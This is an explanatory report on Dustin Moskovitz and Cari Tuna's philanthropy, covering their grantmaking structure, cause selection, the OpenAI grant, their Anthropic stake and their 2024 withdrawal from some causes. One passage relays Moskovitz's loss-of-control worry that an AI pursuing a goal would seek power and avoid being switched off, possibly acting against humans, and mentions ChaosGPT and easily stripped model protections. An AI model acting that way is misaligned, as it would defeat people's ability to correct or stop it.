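# Why Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund AI safety, and how far they steered effective altruism toward it

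## The funders, their foundation and their grantmaker

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple, have long been the largest funders of AI safety and of the effective altruism movement. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, left it in 2008 and ran the software company Asana, of which he is now chairman. Tuna was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. While Moskovitz was busy at Asana, she took up the couple's giving full time (O'Neil 2015, *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*). By then both had signed the Giving Pledge, a campaign started by Bill Gates and Warren Buffett to get billionaires to promise most of their wealth to charity. Tuna, at 25, was the youngest person ever to sign, according to her official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna*. In May 2011 the couple created a foundation, Good Ventures, to give the money away.

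### Effective altruism, AI safety and the far future

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. They compare causes that most donors never compare, such as malaria prevention and the treatment of farmed hens, and try to follow the results even when these conflict with their own enthusiasms. Tuna came to philanthropy with a similar instinct. People advised her to start from her passions, and she told O'Neil that this was "not exactly the approach I was trying to take." She added that she and her colleagues did not agree with everything people in the movement said. Alexander Berger, who now runs the organisation that advises the couple, partly distanced it from the effective altruism label, which he told Smith (2026) had "a lot of baggage", in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He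 also said that the goal behind the label was still core to the organisation's work and that the organisation still paid for much of the movement's infrastructure.

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford's centre for the study of philanthropy (PACS), Tuna described three kinds of work that the couple's advisers support. Some grantees measure what the most capable systems can do, for instance in hacking or biological research. Others develop safeguards, such as methods for detecting when a model is pursuing something its makers did not intend. A third group trains people for the field. The couple's first AI grants date from 2015, and many were small. In 2019 a summer programme for would-be AI safety researchers, now called MATS,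 received $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100.

Two further ideas help to explain why people who care about malaria might also care about AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Longtermists have an obvious reason to worry about existential risk, but so does anyone who thinks a catastrophe could kill most people now alive. Funding work to prevent one therefore does not prove that a donor is a longtermist. *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (Cha, 2014) reports that the couple were already thinking about an asteroid striking the Earth when they decided to give away most of their fortune. A critic of such thinking, William Schambra of the Hudson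 Institute, an American think tank, told O'Neil that trying to calculate how many future lives a donor could save by averting catastrophes was "a total crock."

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

In 2011 and 2012 Tuna kept returning in her research to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had founded in 2007. GiveWell recommends a handful of charities whose results it can document in detail. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two sides had immediately found they shared core values that relatively few others seemed to hold. Good Ventures and GiveWell set up a joint project, first called GiveWell Labs, to look for riskier giving opportunities. It became the Open Philanthropy Project and then Open Philanthropy, an organisation separate from GiveWell. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy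 announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, and said that it wanted to help more funders (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

GiveWell looked for charitable investments that were close to certain to work, while Open Philanthropy's founders expected many of their grants to fail and hoped that a few large successes would make up for the failures. There is usually no trial to consult before making such grants, so somebody has to use judgment.

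Good Ventures holds the couple's charitable money and has no full-time staff. It relies on its two partners for research and recommendations, which it follows closely. In 2023 it funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, including $155 million for GiveWell's charities and related grants. Its grants in other areas of interest came to around $4 million, less than one per cent of the total. Tuna says she and Moskovitz chose this arrangement because they wanted research that other donors could use too, which a private foundation's own staff would have been less likely to provide.

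Formally, Coefficient Giving advises and Good Ventures pays, but their leadership overlaps. Tuna chairs both. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, she and Moskovitz hold two of the four seats on the board that governs Coefficient's grantmaking staff, and two of the four on the board of its research arm. Berger sits on both boards, and Hassenfeld, still GiveWell's chief executive, sits on the first. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated that the couple also covered the organisation's operating costs. Open Philanthropy's main clients therefore chaired it and paid its running costs. This does not make its advice insincere, but readers cannot treat its recommendations as those of an outsider.

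### The path of a grant

A grant usually begins when a staff member, the grant investigator, notices a promising person or organisation and arranges a first conversation. If the investigator wants to continue, senior colleagues read a short write-up and decide whether the idea deserves more time. The investigation typically takes one to three months. The investigator asks what the applicant plans to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how the applicant would use a larger or smaller sum. The investigator's manager and the senior leadership then discuss a fuller write-up and generally decide within two weeks.

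Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* calls a yes at this point "conditional approval", because the company that employs the investigators does not normally pay grants itself. It sends a formal recommendation to a body that can. This may be an affiliated charity, a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts) or the Good Ventures Foundation. The paying body does legal checks and makes its own decision. Afterwards the investigator checks in with the grantee, often every six months, and investigates again if the grant comes up for renewal. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the standard approval.

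The foundation almost never turns down a finished recommendation. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that passed conditional approval went on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. The donors can exert influence much earlier, though. In the first years every grant needed the agreement of both Tuna and Karnofsky, then the executive director. Open Philanthropy explained at the time that the two worked with investigators daily and checked in more than once before a decision, whereas at some other foundations a benefactor reviews proposals at periodic meetings.

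By March 2017 they had loosened this control with what they called the 50/40/10 rule. At least half of a programme officer's grantmaking had to go to grants whose case Tuna and Karnofsky understood and supported. Up to another 40 per cent could go to grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 per cent had to pass only basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy itself. An officer could therefore commit up to half of a portfolio to grants that had not convinced the donor. The idea was to choose experts carefully and then trust them. This shifted influence from Tuna's opinion of individual grants to the choice of causes and of the people to run them. The couple made a choice of causes in 2024, when they withdrew from several smaller ones.

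### Choosing causes

Open Philanthropy chose causes for their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Coefficient Giving still does. A cause is important if it greatly affects many individuals. It is neglected if it gets little attention or money from others relative to its importance, and tractable if a funder has a realistic way of making progress on it. The reasoning behind the neglectedness test is that the first donors to a cause tend to fund the best opportunities, so a new donor can often achieve more where few others give.

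Lead poisoning shows how the tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability work together. Open Philanthropy reported in its review of 2024 that lead had a higher estimated death toll than malaria but had received less than one two-hundredth as much philanthropic and aid funding. Lead was therefore important and neglected, but a problem may be neglected because nobody can do much about it. Tuna told Stanford PACS that to judge tractability, her advisers look for a credible account of how the work would bring about change, people with the right expertise, and progress that can come in steps. They identified lead as a possible focus in 2019 but waited, partly for more data, a delay Tuna now regrets. In 2024 they launched a fund with other donors that raised $104 million for four years, more than doubling philanthropic spending on lead in low- and middle-income countries.

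AI was a harder case. It was clearly neglected, since few philanthropists paid any attention to its dangers in 2015, but its importance depended on forecasts about a technology that did not yet exist. Its tractability was also uncertain. Berger recalled in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early grants felt highly speculative and that the field lacked both talent and a clear strategy. A slightly more sceptical funder applying the same tests could have passed AI over. Berger, who then worked on global health, initially doubted that the work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought.

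The tests also don't settle how much money each chosen cause should get. In his letter, Berger describes the traditional approach as "marginalist", meaning that the last dollar spent on one cause should do about as much good as the last dollar spent on another. If it doesn't, money should move to where it does more. A researcher can estimate this from data when comparing two malaria programmes. Comparing malaria with AI also requires deciding how to weigh a well-measured benefit to people alive today against a small change in the probability of a disaster. The researcher must decide, too, how much people in later centuries should count, which no experiment can answer. Tuna conceded something close to this in 2015, when she told O'Neil that "we don't think there is an objectively best cause" and that they were trying to make the best bets they could.

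### The scale of the giving

The couple started slowly. By December 2015 Good Ventures had made $77 million in grants, and Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking came to $15.4 million. By the time of Tuna's 2026 interview they had given away more than $5 billion. In September 2026 Smith put the total for Coefficient Giving at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna and the rest from other donors. The organisation directed just over $1 billion in 2025 and was on track for $2 billion in 2026.

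The couple meant from the beginning to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, whereas many foundations preserve their capital and pay out a small part of it each year. The amount they would need to give away has grown with their fortune, which Forbes estimated at more than $9 billion in 2015 and at about $20 billion in a later article excerpted in Good Ventures' *In the News*. The foundation's spending did not approach a rate that would use up the money in time until around 2024.

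Their largest commitment came recently, from a wish to spend faster. On 30 November 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their planned support for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion to expand GiveWell's malaria grantmaking. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed the acceleration primarily to "Dustin and Cari’s wish" to give sooner. Reid also defended giving sooner: much more money for global health will probably arrive in a few years, which makes good opportunities cheaper to fund now, and charities need time to grow. The donors' preference set the pace, and their advisers supported it with analysis. The commitment is for global health and nearly equals everything the couple had given to all causes by the time of the Stanford interview, so growth in their AI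 grants alone does not show that they came to prefer AI to their other causes.

Other donors supply a growing share of the money. They accounted for about 15 per cent of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 and roughly a fifth in 2025, when they contributed over $200 million, more than twice as much as the year before. Many of them give only to particular causes. Berger warned in Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 that this was making the spread of grants across causes a less accurate guide to what the organisation's leaders would recommend if they could choose freely.

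Much of effective altruism's money moved toward AI. The donors may have wanted this, their advisers may have talked them into it, or the evidence about AI may have changed enough to persuade any careful funder. These explanations are hard to separate because the evidence reached Moskovitz and Tuna largely through advisers they had chosen for their judgment. When donors and advisers agreed, the grants would look much the same whoever was leading. The couple's statements about their own reasons may help separate the explanations, as may the occasions when they and their advisers wanted different things.

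## The reasons they give for funding AI safety

### Two changes of mind

Neither Moskovitz nor Tuna started out worried about AI. Moskovitz's fullest account of how he changed his mind is in Stratechery's October 2025 *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. He had been investing in AI since 2012 through Vicarious, a research company. When he and Tuna began funding groups close to the effective altruists, he found that AI risk mattered a lot to them, and he dismissed it as "sci-fi". He assumed that engineers would develop a powerful system on computers cut off from other networks, keep it secure and turn it off if there was a problem.

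He now calls that view "so dumb". He says the first thing developers do with a new system is connect it to the internet, and they show it off without limiting what it can reach because that makes the best demonstration. He had also expected that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, but then somebody made ChaosGPT, a program instructed to destroy the world.

He had been wrong about the technology too. In the days of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, he said that such models couldn't do maths and would never scale. He later reviewed these statements and found that they had proved wrong. But they show only that he underestimated what AI would be able to do. His belief that people will lose control of AI or misuse it rests more on how carelessly he has seen companies and hobbyists deploy it.

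Moskovitz describes himself as "pretty much a short timelines person". People with short timelines believe that AI able to transform or endanger society is likely within a few years. Later in the same interview he said that he doesn't know what will happen, but that his range of possibilities includes short timelines, and that this makes it worth acting. This weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to justify funding, because a funder can prepare for a disaster without thinking it the most likely outcome.

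In August 2023, Moskovitz described the disasters he has in mind to the podcaster Tim Ferriss (Ferriss, in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*). One is an engineered pandemic. A language model could help someone trying to make a pathogen get past steps where they would otherwise be stuck, and biology has no equivalent of uranium, a scarce material that governments can control. Moskovitz thought the models of 2023 helped only a little and worried about those one to three generations later. The other is loss of control. A system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has reason to gain resources and power and to avoid being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Humans are the most likely to switch it off, so it might act against them. Moskovitz thought people could solve these problems, as they had solved others, but was not sure they would have the decades such work usually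 takes.

Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health and development, where the work felt tangible. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety but didn't fully feel their urgency. That changed gradually, rather than through any single argument, as she watched AI progress speed up year after year and trusted the colleagues who were closest to it. She feels no less urgency about global health than before. She said she has changed her mind most about the importance of letting the people who understand a subject best set the direction, even when it feels less intuitive to her.

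Tuna therefore gives her advisers much of the credit. In a comment under Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Moskovitz likewise wrote that the couple's giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, particularly in farm animal welfare and AI, which other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned.

The dates support their account. The first AI grants went out in 2015, when Tuna did not yet feel the urgency, and Moskovitz was still sceptical about language models some four years later. The early grants therefore look more like a bet on their advisers' judgment than a result of the couple's own enthusiasm. By 2025 Moskovitz had strong opinions of his own. He told Stratechery that he had been getting drawn into disagreements with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but lacked the time to argue his side. He said that wanting to focus on AI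 was probably the main reason he stepped down as Asana's chief executive, although he had also found the job exhausting.

### What the market pays for

Both founders also give an economic reason for funding AI safety. Tuna told Stanford PACS that companies have extremely strong commercial incentives to make AI more capable, but no comparable incentives to make sure it is deployed safely. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, two of the couple's advisers, Berger and Oehlsen, call this a market failure of the kind that philanthropy is often well placed to address. A company can sell a more capable model, but most of the benefit of lowering the risk of a global catastrophe goes to people who will never pay the company. Spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the 2015 level, and there is no comparable customer demand for research on preventing catastrophe.

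Moskovitz puts more weight on competition. He told Ferriss that safety work takes money and time, and a company that does it may no longer have the most powerful model. He could imagine one careful laboratory doing everything right, but there were at least ten other developers. Some of them release their models openly, and anyone who downloads one can easily remove its protections. At the time he was reassured by the people who ran the leading laboratories. He knew Sam Altman of OpenAI very well, was close to the team at Anthropic, and considered the leaders of both companies "true believers" in safety.

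AI companies have some commercial reasons to be careful. Moskovitz expects "something pretty bad" to happen with AI and thinks the reaction will hurt both the laboratories and Asana, so a slower pace would be better for business. Asana also sells its AI features partly on their security. Incentives like these work best against failures that customers notice and can blame on a particular company. They are much weaker against a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage, and Berger and Oehlsen say they focus on these worst cases.

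The market-failure argument doesn't put AI ahead of other causes, though. In the same interview, Tuna used it to explain why the diseases of the world's poorest people persist, saying that companies see too little profit in treating them. A donor who accepts her reasoning has grounds to fund both malaria treatment and AI safety, and still has to decide how to divide the money.

### Existential risk "without longtermism math"

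Moskovitz commented on that division on 25 February 2023. Two days earlier, Karnofsky had told the effective altruists' online forum that he would step back from running Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety directly, which left Berger as sole chief executive (Karnofsky (2023), in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*). A reader, Jack Malde, thought Berger put global health ahead of longtermist causes and asked whether longtermist grants might now shrink. Moskovitz answered that this oversimplified Berger's views and that he expected those grants to grow. He thought they were underfunding existential risk "even without longtermism math", that is, even without counting the value of future generations.

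He gave two reasons. The first was that "FTXF", the charitable foundation linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone away. Bankman-Fried had backed several efforts to reduce the danger from AI, according to Fortune (2025), and FTX's collapse in November 2022 had left existential risk more neglected. The second reason was that his own AI timelines had shortened over the previous five years or so. If the danger is close, it threatens people who are alive now, and a funder has less time to act. He added that Open Philanthropy had not spent its full theoretical budget the year before anyway.

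Moskovitz also wrote that this was one of the few decisions "the 4 of us" (himself, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger) had always made together. He did not define the decision, but Malde had asked about the balance between longtermist and other giving. On that question, then, the donors did more than approve their advisers' proposals. He called his view "mostly shared", which suggests some disagreement but doesn't show who disagreed or about what.

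He has consistently left future generations out of his argument. Six months later he told Ferriss that he didn't like to go too far into them because in practice they didn't matter much to the decision. The threats, he said, were "quite soon" and would affect people alive today.

To see what this position requires, suppose that a funder spends $1 billion on reducing the risk of human extinction. The sum is realistic, since Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to move about that much from Good Ventures in AI grants in 2026. The reductions in risk are invented for illustration, because nobody can measure them. Lives saved "in expectation" are the number of people who would die multiplied by the reduction in the probability that they die.

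| Assumed cut in extinction risk | Lives saved in expectation, out of 8 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0028 percentage points | about 224,000 | about $4,500 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |

The middle row is roughly the break-even point with malaria nets. Effective altruists debating this question have often used a figure of about $4,500 for saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities. GiveWell revises its estimates, but a change of a thousand dollars or so would matter little beside the tenfold difference between the top and bottom rows. If $1 billion cuts existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, it saves more than three times as many lives in expectation as the same money spent on nets, even if future people are not counted. If it achieves a tenth of that cut, nets come out ahead by almost as much.

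The forum essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* similarly calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the kind of charity GiveWell supports could save for $30 million. The essay argues that donors are unlikely to face such a close choice in practice, partly because $30 million could probably buy a much better chance than that. This is possible, but it is the point in dispute. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2020 their colleague Luke Muehlhauser could not tell whether tighter regulation of AI in America and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it. Precise estimates of an effect are mostly guesses when a funder is unsure even of its direction.

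The table counts only extinction, so it understates the value of a grant that prevents a pandemic that would kill a hundred million people. But even if the case for funding AI safety held for Open Philanthropy's AI budget in early 2023, it may be weaker for the last few hundred million dollars of a much larger budget. AI safety also competes with causes other than malaria. The couple fund work on farm animal welfare, and a donor who gives real weight to the suffering of hens may find that better housing for them does even more good per dollar.

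If future people are not counted, AI safety is competitive with the couple's other causes but not clearly better. A donor who wanted to put most of a fortune into it would need either to be optimistic about what the money can achieve or to care somewhat about later generations. In 2023, soon after another large funder had vanished, Moskovitz said only that the couple should spend more on AI safety than they were spending, which is plausible given the figures above.

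### The grant to OpenAI

The couple's money has also gone to companies that build the technology they worry about. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a board seat for Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the reason for the grant was the partnership, not the work the money would pay for. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on making AI systems do what people intend. He stayed on the board until 2021.

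Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Critics objected to the grant almost at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Benjamin Ross Hoffman wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money, because the endorsement marked it as a venture that people worried about AI could support.

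Moskovitz later defended the grant on the forum, after reviewing messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. Other early backers might also have given more, since together they had pledged up to $1 billion. He hoped the grant had slowed the race a little, and was "quite skeptical" that it had added to it.

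Moskovitz is surely right that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, since it had been running for more than a year when the grant came. His critics on the forum mostly worried instead that the grant sped OpenAI up. One argued that frontier AI research depends partly on luck, so a laboratory with more money can afford more attempts and is more likely to find something impressive before its funds run out. Moskovitz replied that when he was on the board of Vicarious, investors put in new money without waiting for a breakthrough, because they liked the story and saw small milestones. This makes it believable that OpenAI would have found $30 million elsewhere. But it doesn't answer Hoffman's point about the endorsement, which no other investor could have supplied and which may have helped OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away.

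The benefits, on which Open Philanthropy had based its case for the partnership, are equally hard for outsiders to check. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but Moskovitz was unsure how much more anyone could legally share.

### The stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz eventually fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). By then, Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, which was supposed to put safety first. The couple were among its earliest investors, and Moskovitz became a non-voting observer on its board. Anthropic's shares began trading on the day of the article, after a share sale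 that raised a record $81.3 billion (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). The couple's stake would be worth billions.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, their spokesman told the Times. He declined to name the nonprofit. In a statement to the newspaper, Moskovitz said, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other company at the frontier should slow down.

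He had been uneasy about the arrangement for some time. In the Stratechery interview he called it a "super real tension" that work on making AI better may also make it more dangerous. He said this was true even of safety research such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and he did not feel he had resolved the tension.

People who fund most of the work on AI safety and also own part of an AI company have a conflict of interest. They might spare that company from criticism or avoid grants that could hurt its value. The transfer addresses the simplest objection, that the couple stand to get richer, but it doesn't remove the conflict entirely. If the nonprofit spends its money on causes they favour, a rise in Anthropic's share price still means more money for those causes. Grantees who hope for some of it may also hesitate to criticise the company, at a time when Nolan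 (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

Until somebody identifies the nonprofit that holds the shares, outsiders can't tell how much say Moskovitz and Tuna have over when it sells them or what it funds. An American private foundation has to list its investments in a public tax return, but a donor-advised fund can hold shares without publicly disclosing whose account they are in.

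Moskovitz's public statements give some evidence against bias. On the day Anthropic went public, he called on all the leading AI companies to slow down, which an investor trying to protect the share price would be unlikely to do, although a general slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone. In October 2025, while still an observer on Anthropic's board, he had distanced himself from effective altruists who wanted a pause in AI development and pointed out that he had not signed their letter. A critic could attribute that to his stake in the company, but he said in the same interview that the industry should slow down, and he had already given up any personal profit. His position seems to have hardened as AI advanced, and his finances don't explain the change.

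Karnofsky, the couple's main adviser, had his own conflict of interest because he had married Daniela Amodei, who became president of Anthropic. In March 2023 he told questioners on the forum that she had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. In May 2024 he wrote that she was not planning to sell all of her shares. One commenter, Adam Scholl, guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI. Karnofsky has since gone to work for Anthropic. His conflict is a reason to look hard at the advice the couple received about AI companies from 2021, when Anthropic was founded, until he left Open Philanthropy. It cannot explain why he first steered them toward AI, because he did so years before Anthropic existed.

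## The 2024 withdrawal from some causes

For years Moskovitz and Tuna kept funding new causes that their advisers found. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and that, in the near term, it no longer planned to enter new causes by default. A sub-cause is one line of work within a larger programme, such as insect welfare within farm animal welfare. The exits came to less than 5 per cent of the foundation's annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area, and no whole programme closed. Five per cent of what Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 would be about $29 million.

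Good Ventures had been adding causes quickly so that it could spend the couple's fortune in time. It wrote that this had "stretched us too thin", because its leaders had to put significant time and energy into each cause. They now wanted fewer strategies and to feel "more bought in" on those they kept. The foundation apologised to the grantees it was dropping, told them that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. It also wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

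Berger confirmed this on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Good Ventures had not deferred to his organisation on the costs and benefits, and that his programme staff would now face a higher bar for any grant that needed the couple's attention. Because the donors and their advisers had openly wanted different things, the episode is unusually good evidence about which of them was leading.

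One forum user feared that the couple were moving money from animals to AI. Another replied that the farm animal budget would stay the same, with money from the dropped projects going to other farm animal work, and that the couple were also dropping some AI work. The cuts therefore changed what the couple would support within each programme much more than how they divided money between programmes.

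### Which causes they left

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the causes it was leaving, so grantees and forum users put one together. An early version, from a user who knew the animal charities best, listed wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing. Research on digital minds is about whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Berger had also named digital minds, but as a new area that his staff had hoped to explore and Good Ventures would not fund.

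The exit from wild animal welfare is the best documented. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity trying to build a science of wild animals' welfare, told its supporters that it was losing its biggest donor. In July 2024, New York University received $200,000 for similar work. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* calls this an "exit grant".

Oliver Habryka reported the more contentious items. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Both are centres of the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear thinking and the dangers of AI, which overlaps with effective altruism. He listed rationality community building, human genetic engineering and reproductive technology, and anything politically right-leaning. He guessed that Good Ventures would also refuse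 to fund most public communication about AI and most "macrostrategy", research on big questions about humanity's long-run future.

There is good evidence that Good Ventures withdrew from the rationality community. Lightcone said that Good Ventures would not accept future recommendations to fund it, in a statement Pollock reprinted in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding*. Moskovitz had already written, soon after the June announcement, that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community. Open Philanthropy had begun pulling back from part of Lightcone even earlier. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 exit grant for Lightcone's other work.

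Habryka seems to have overstated the exit from right-leaning work. He had heard that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance team, replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had indeed ruled out funding "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but that the boundaries were fuzzy and much less strict than Habryka had heard. He said Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that involved Republicans, and his team recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. He thought millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such projects, but his team had found few good enough to fund. Habryka doubted this, and suspected that the team didn't know the people who could do the work. Nobody at Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy seems to have publicly confirmed the exit from genetic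 engineering.

### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz defended the decision in a long series of comments on the forum. He has since deleted his account, and the forum now labels his comments "anonymous", along with those of some other users. A saved copy of his profile shows several of his comments under his name, and other users answered or quoted many of the rest as his.

Moskovitz repeatedly said that making a grant takes more than money. He named "energy, attention, stress, political influence" and wrote that these were "more finite than capital". While the couple were expanding their giving, their capital had felt almost infinite, and they had assumed their other resources were too. He now felt that AI safety deserved more of those other resources "in this period of time", and hoped he wouldn't always feel that way.

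Moskovitz gave two examples of such burdens. The couple's national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in the work and was willing to accept the stress. He was less sure about insect welfare. After thinking about it for a long time, he still wasn't convinced that money should go to insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, though he thought he could be. He preferred that somebody who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel". The sums were small, but insect welfare was one of a growing number of small areas within farm animal welfare, and each took some of his energy. He wrote that when the couple pulled back, they looked for areas that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential".

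They had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but this failed because Moskovitz couldn't tell, when a grant came up, whether he would later regret it. The couple's early 50/40/10 rule had relied on trust in programme officers. Moskovitz wrote that he had deferred "for a really long time, until it became too much". He had disagreed with the results too often to keep trusting people by default, including his own advisers: "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

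Somebody suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent organisation to make the strange grants, so that nobody could blame the couple for them. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, and his team had told him it was naive. To show why, he gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney of San Francisco whose policies divided the city. Many people there disliked the couple for supposedly supporting Boudin. Moskovitz hadn't voted for him, and the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. The couple published a statement explaining this, but it made little difference.

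Moskovitz also cared about what his money funded, whether or not anyone else noticed. He was tired of seeing someone he loathed given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". This seems to have been central to his break with the rationality community. Its members value what they call decoupling, which means judging a claim separately from its social implications and from the speaker's other beliefs. Moskovitz thought that in practice this had become a purity test, and that the community welcomed people with fringe opinions "so long as they had at least one true+contrarian view". He cited a recent forum post as a stark example. Other users thought he meant the dispute over Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven that month, which critics attacked for including people with racist views. Habryka replied that refusing to dismiss all of a person's ideas is very different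 from welcoming that person into the community, which he described as extremely selective about whom it respects.

### Reputation, responsibility and attention

Habryka thinks the main reason was reputation, and he argued this at length in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a 2025 episode of a podcast by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said Moskovitz began to worry more about his public image around mid-2023 or early 2024, which severely restricted Open Philanthropy. By his account, a project had to be *obviously* safe for the couple's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send anyone and supplied a written response instead. Habryka also had a grievance, since his organisation had lost its largest source of money, and he believes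 that Open Philanthropy's work as a whole does more harm than good.

Habryka had guessed in the forum thread that the couple had strong opinions about work that could hurt their public reputation or was "weird" in a way that might impose more costs on them. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, and that the costs also fell on the movement. He said research on digital minds, for instance, encouraged people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He then withdrew the reply because he felt everybody had misunderstood it. He had meant to endorse the second half of Habryka's sentence, about costs in general, but readers had heard only the first half, about reputation. He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He had already complained that talk of "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame".

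Another commenter in the thread thought Moskovitz was motivated by personal responsibility. On this view, he believes he must answer for what his money does, even when a grant looks good on balance, and would rather do a few things well than many badly. Moskovitz replied that whether he endorsed a grant explained some of the decision but not all of it. A later commenter, who admitted to knowing little of the background, argued under *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the forum's page for the podcast, that Moskovitz simply thought some of what the rationality community tolerated was racist and wrong. The commenter suggested that people mention reputation in such disputes because it is quicker than arguing about racism.

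The couple's choice of cuts suggests that avoiding bad press was not their main motive. One forum user observed that most of the hostile coverage in the previous year had been about FTX, billionaire philanthropy and AI as an existential risk, and that the couple were keeping their AI work. Wild animal welfare, which they gave up, had attracted little hostile coverage, and Wild Animal Initiative reported that scientists were generally receptive to it. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be a lot of negative attention and said that he came from the "less is less" school of public relations. So reputation mattered somewhat, but he was willing to accept bad press for work he believed in.

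Personal responsibility explains the break with the rationality community well, but it explains much less about the exit from insect welfare, where Moskovitz doubted that the work should be a priority and didn't object to what anyone was doing.

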